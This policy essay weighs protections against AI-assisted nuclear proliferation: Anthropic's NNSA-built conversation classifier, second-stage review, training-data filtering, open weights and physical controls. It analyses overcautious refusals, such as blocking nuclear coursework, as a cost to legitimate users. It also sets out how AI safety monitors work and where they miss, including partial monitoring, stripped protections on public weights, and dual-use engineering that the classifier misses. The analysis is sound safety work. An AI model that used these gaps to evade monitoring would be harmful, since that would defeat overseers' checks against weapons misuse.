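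## Which protections reduce the risk, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Developers and governments are choosing protections before anyone has run such a trial. The best-documented protection for nuclear subjects is a classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA to label conversations with Claude as concerning or benign.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier

NNSA couldn't share much of what it knew about which questions would worry a weapons specialist because that knowledge is secret, and Anthropic couldn't share real conversations because it had to protect its users' data. NNSA therefore supplied its releasable list of risk indicators and some example prompts. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of artificial test conversations, some concerning and some harmless.

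Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of the whole set correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) at first described the remaining 5.2 percent as harmless conversations wrongly labelled harmful, but was later corrected to say they were harmful conversations the classifier had missed. The difference matters because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so flagging 5.2 percent of them would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check.

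By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was using the classifier to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other checks. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know about the classifier. This is encouraging, but those prompts may have resembled the artificial test set because they were written to be alarming. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier also flagged real users' conversations that were only about those events.

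Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, considers such a classifier pointless if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. But a flag can reveal that someone is trying to develop a weapon, even if Claude's answers don't help them.

### What the test figures imply

The three published percentages are enough to work out the make-up of the test. Let h be the share of test conversations that were harmful. The classifier got 94.8 percent of those right and all of the others, so

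0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962, which gives h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73 percent of the test conversations were harmful. That mix is reasonable for testing whether the classifier recognises danger, but it leaves few harmless conversations for measuring false alarms. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 artificial prompts. If the reported test used exactly 300, about 80 of them were harmless.

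Zero errors among 80 is a good result, but it does not mean that the error rate is zero. The highest false-alarm rate r that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent level, satisfies

(1 − r)⁸⁰ = 0.05.

A classifier that wrongly flagged about 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake. Anthropic wrote that the test suggested its system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty conversations are too few to support such a broad claim, and Anthropic describes false alarms about the Middle East in the same announcement, so at least one kind of legitimate discussion did trigger the system.

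When harmful conversations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged conversations are legitimate. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. Ten million conversations would then include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier with a 95% detection rate would catch about 95 of them.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 370,000 | About 1 in 4,000 |
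| 0.1% | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

The detection rate is the same in every row, so readers can learn very little about how often a flag is right from a headline figure of 95 or 96 percent.

The false-alarm rate across all traffic is almost certainly lower than 3.7 percent. The harmless test conversations were presumably about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, since the classifier has to distinguish those topics from weapons work. Most people ask Claude about other things, and the classifier is unlikely to flag a request for a recipe. If only one conversation in 1,000 concerned nuclear matters, and only those conversations produced false alarms, there would be fewer than 400 false alarms in ten million conversations, and about one flag in five would be real.

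A larger artificial test would not easily settle which of these accounts is right. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. It could learn more by reviewing a sample of flags from real traffic and publishing the share that were correct.

### Why a second review matters

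Anthropic reviews flagged conversations in a second stage it calls hierarchical summarization, which considers several of them together and so has more context than the classifier. A single question about a bombed nuclear site may look alarming, but several such questions in the week of the bombing are plainly about the news. In the Middle East cases, the second stage correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

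Suppose a second stage keeps 90 percent of the real cases and only 1 percent of the false alarms. In the worst row of the table, the 370,000 false alarms fall to 3,700 and the 95 real cases to about 85, so one in 44 of the remaining flags is real. People could read that many conversations. However, the two stages together catch only 85 percent of harmful conversations, compared with 95 percent for the first stage alone. The gain also depends on the second stage not repeating the first one's mistakes, so it needs information that the first one lacked.

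The second-stage review can protect wrongly flagged users only if no action is taken against them before it finishes. A classifier that immediately stopped Claude's answer would inconvenience every user it wrongly flagged, even if a reviewer cleared them an hour later. Anthropic describes its nuclear classifier as a monitoring tool. A fairly high rate of false alarms is tolerable for monitoring, but a classifier that blocks answers needs a much lower rate.

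Monitoring only part of the traffic can still detect a programme that uses the model for months. If Anthropic checked one conversation in ten (an invented share), the classifier would flag about 9.5 percent of harmful conversations. A programme that held 20 harmful conversations would then have about an 86 percent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming each flag is independent.

A more serious limit is that much of the engineering behind fissile material is also used in the civil nuclear industry. NNSA's indicators concern the development of nuclear weapons, and the classifier has to avoid flagging discussions of nuclear energy. The Frontier Model Forum similarly finds that knowledge that is harmful by itself is harder to identify for theft and sabotage than in biology or chemistry. A classifier that caught every question a centrifuge team might ask would also flag many questions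 from the nuclear industry. The existing classifier is therefore probably better at detecting people who ask about weapons than at detecting engineers working on a plant, who are the people a model could help most with fissile material.

### Who bears the cost of mistakes

False alarms and needless refusals mostly affect people who discuss nuclear subjects often, so an average over all users understates the burden on them. A policy researcher might have 200 such conversations in a year. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag about seven of them. Even at 0.1 percent, the researcher would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm, while somebody who asks about nuclear power once a year would almost never have one.

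Anthropic's example of excessive caution is a system that refuses to help with nuclear engineering coursework. Such a refusal denies the student an explanation and adds almost no security, because any proliferator can find the same material in a textbook. A refusal reduces the risk only if the answer would have given a proliferator help beyond what other available sources provide. Developers therefore have little reason to refuse questions about introductory reactor physics.

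Reactor engineers lose working time when protections block legitimate requests. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory was piloting Claude for coding and other tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. A request blocked in the middle of a simulation could delay a project, though a laboratory of that size can complain to the supplier and expect an answer.

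Inspectors are probably the hardest case. IAEA staff look for undeclared enrichment and reprocessing, so they need to know what a hidden programme would look like, and their questions may resemble a proliferator's even to a careful reader. They also handle information that states have given them in confidence, and a review of their conversations that clears them may still show a private company which country they were thinking about. Policy researchers and journalists have a milder version of the same problem, and some may avoid a subject if they think a stranger will read the conversation.

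Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by agreeing terms with institutions that vouch for their staff. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an early 2025 agreement that would give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's latest models. For work on securing nuclear weapons and materials, OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearance would provide "careful and selective review of use cases". This arrangement suits a national laboratory but doesn't help a student at a small university in a country without a nuclear industry, who has nobody to vouch for them and whose questions may look the most suspicious.

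### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove selected documents before training, so that the model never learns their contents. The Frontier Model Forum lists this method, called data filtering, as a possible protection. It says the method shows promise but its effectiveness is still an open research question.

Unlike a classifier, filtering the training data builds the protection into the model, so it stays in place wherever the model is used. It also doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations. Filtering should work best on material that is rare, specific and of little legitimate use, because removing a few documents then removes most of the knowledge and affects few legitimate users.

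Knowledge about the fuel cycle mostly doesn't fit that description. If Kemp is right that a basic centrifuge now depends on ordinary engineering, a filter would have to remove ordinary engineering, which would make the model useless to people who build pumps and turbines. A filter also has no effect on documents a user already has. In Ji and Boriskina's tests, GPT-5.4 could not write a single complete file correctly until it had the manual. A state could supply its own technical records in the same way.

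Someone also has to choose what to remove. A list of the most useful public documents on a sensitive subject is itself sensitive, as the censored bibliography of the Nth Country report showed. Most developers don't employ anyone qualified to write such a list. NNSA could help as it did with the classifier, by providing general descriptions that companies are allowed to read.

The limits that filtering training data places on legitimate users are harder to reverse than those of a classifier. A developer can relax a classifier for a trusted laboratory within minutes, but restoring filtered knowledge requires more training or giving the laboratory the documents. I still think filtering out the narrowest material is a worthwhile precaution for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because few other protections remain in place after publication.

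### When the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish them so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't monitor conversations on those computers, cut off a user's access, or recall the copies.

Case Lackner and Kara (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that developers' protections are much less dependable for models with public weights, because malicious users can disable the protections. They add that some developers may never include adequate protections, whether from haste, ignorance or malice. Since nobody can rely on every developer, they expect the people who protect nuclear sites to do most of the work of reducing the risk. The paper came out of workshops that the Frontier Model Forum funded, and its conclusion suits AI developers, but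 its reasoning about public weights holds regardless of the funding.

Public weights also limit how much any hosted service's protections can reduce the risk. Suppose a team has a 30 percent chance of completing a task with literature alone, 45 percent with the best downloadable model, and 55 percent with the best hosted one. The hosted model adds 25 points over literature alone, but blocking access to it removes only 10, because the team can use the downloadable model instead. The gap between downloadable and hosted models may be small for routine desk work. In Idaho National Laboratory's tests, a downloadable model came fairly close to GPT 5.2 once both had the same tool.

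Protections on hosted models mostly delay misuse until downloadable models can do the same work. The delay may be valuable, since governments can use it to improve inspections or security at nuclear sites. Downloadable models also have legitimate uses. An organisation with confidential data, such as an inspectorate, can run one without sending its questions to a company.

### Have other developers followed?

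Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced a nuclear classifier built with NNSA. When the Forum discussed classifiers in January 2026, it presented them as an option and named no company that had adopted Anthropic's. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is at an earlier stage and aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and protections. OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories gives scientists access to its models and does not replace a classifier.

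Companies may have unannounced classifiers. They also have reasons to wait, since nuclear conversations are rare and OpenAI, for example, has no nuclear threshold that would oblige it to act. Developers outside the United States may be unable to join, because NNSA would have to be willing to share its indicators with them.

The original partnership then ran into trouble. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. There appears to be no public account of how this affected the joint nuclear work. Anthropic could keep running its existing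 classifier, but without NNSA it would struggle to update the indicators or check new versions, so a dispute unrelated to nuclear risk could cause the protection to lapse.

### Controls on material, equipment and people

Older controls work equally well regardless of where a proliferator gets its advice or whether a model's weights are public. But they also burden people who have no interest in weapons.

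| Control | The case for it | Main weakness | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | They restrict equipment that a model can't supply, and purchases can expose a programme | A competent state may make a basic version itself | Civil industries that import the same goods |
| IAEA safeguards | Inspectors can detect diversion whatever its technical source | Undeclared plants, and states that refuse access | Plant operators, who must keep accounts and host inspectors |
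| Security of material | It blocks the theft route for every group, however well informed | It doesn't stop a state from making its own material | Site operators, and the public if they withhold information |
| Work for weapons specialists | It gives experienced people a reason not to sell their skills | Nobody can count the sales it prevented | Taxpayers |

Employing weapons specialists in civilian work has a clear precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Governments had reason to worry about private sales of expertise, since German advisers had sold theirs to Iraq. Better models could weaken the case for such schemes, because a proliferator that can ask a model has less need to hire an adviser. But a model can't demonstrate a procedure or examine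 a faulty machine in person, so the most experienced specialists will still be worth employing in civilian work.

Physical controls become more valuable as models improve. In the earlier invented example, an actor had a 50 percent chance of getting the knowledge it needed and a 10 percent chance of getting the material. Halving the chance of getting the material lowers the overall chance of success from 5 to 2.5 percent, or by 2.5 points. If a model has raised the chance of getting the knowledge to 80 percent, the same security improvement lowers the overall chance from 8 to 4 percent, or by 4 points. A protection that cancelled half of the model's help would lower it from 8 to 6.5 percent, or by 1.5 points.

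That comparison leaves out the time and money each measure takes. A developer can add a classifier in months, while halving the chance of theft might take years of spending at many sites in many countries. The classifier also gives an early sign that someone is interested, which a fence can't. Governments that can afford only one further measure should usually spend the money on securing material that is known to be weakly protected. But neither governments nor developers save much by waiting for the other, because developers can't guard a reactor and governments can't easily monitor a chatbot.

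According to the Frontier Model Forum, nuclear security combines imperfect measures through defence in depth and a graded approach. Defence in depth uses several independent layers, so that one failure does not let an attacker through. The graded approach reserves the strictest measures for the most sensitive targets. For language models, this approach would favour close review of the few conversations that concern weapons or sensitive fuel-cycle work, and very light treatment of everything else that mentions uranium.

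Both the Forum and Case Lackner and Kara also want the nuclear industry to reconsider how much it publishes about its sites, because models can combine scattered documents that few people would have the patience to read. Publishing less would hurt local residents, journalists and independent safety researchers, who use the same documents to hold operators to account. Operators can't retrieve what others have already copied, so a sensible policy would concentrate on new documents, withholding details of security arrangements but still publishing safety records.
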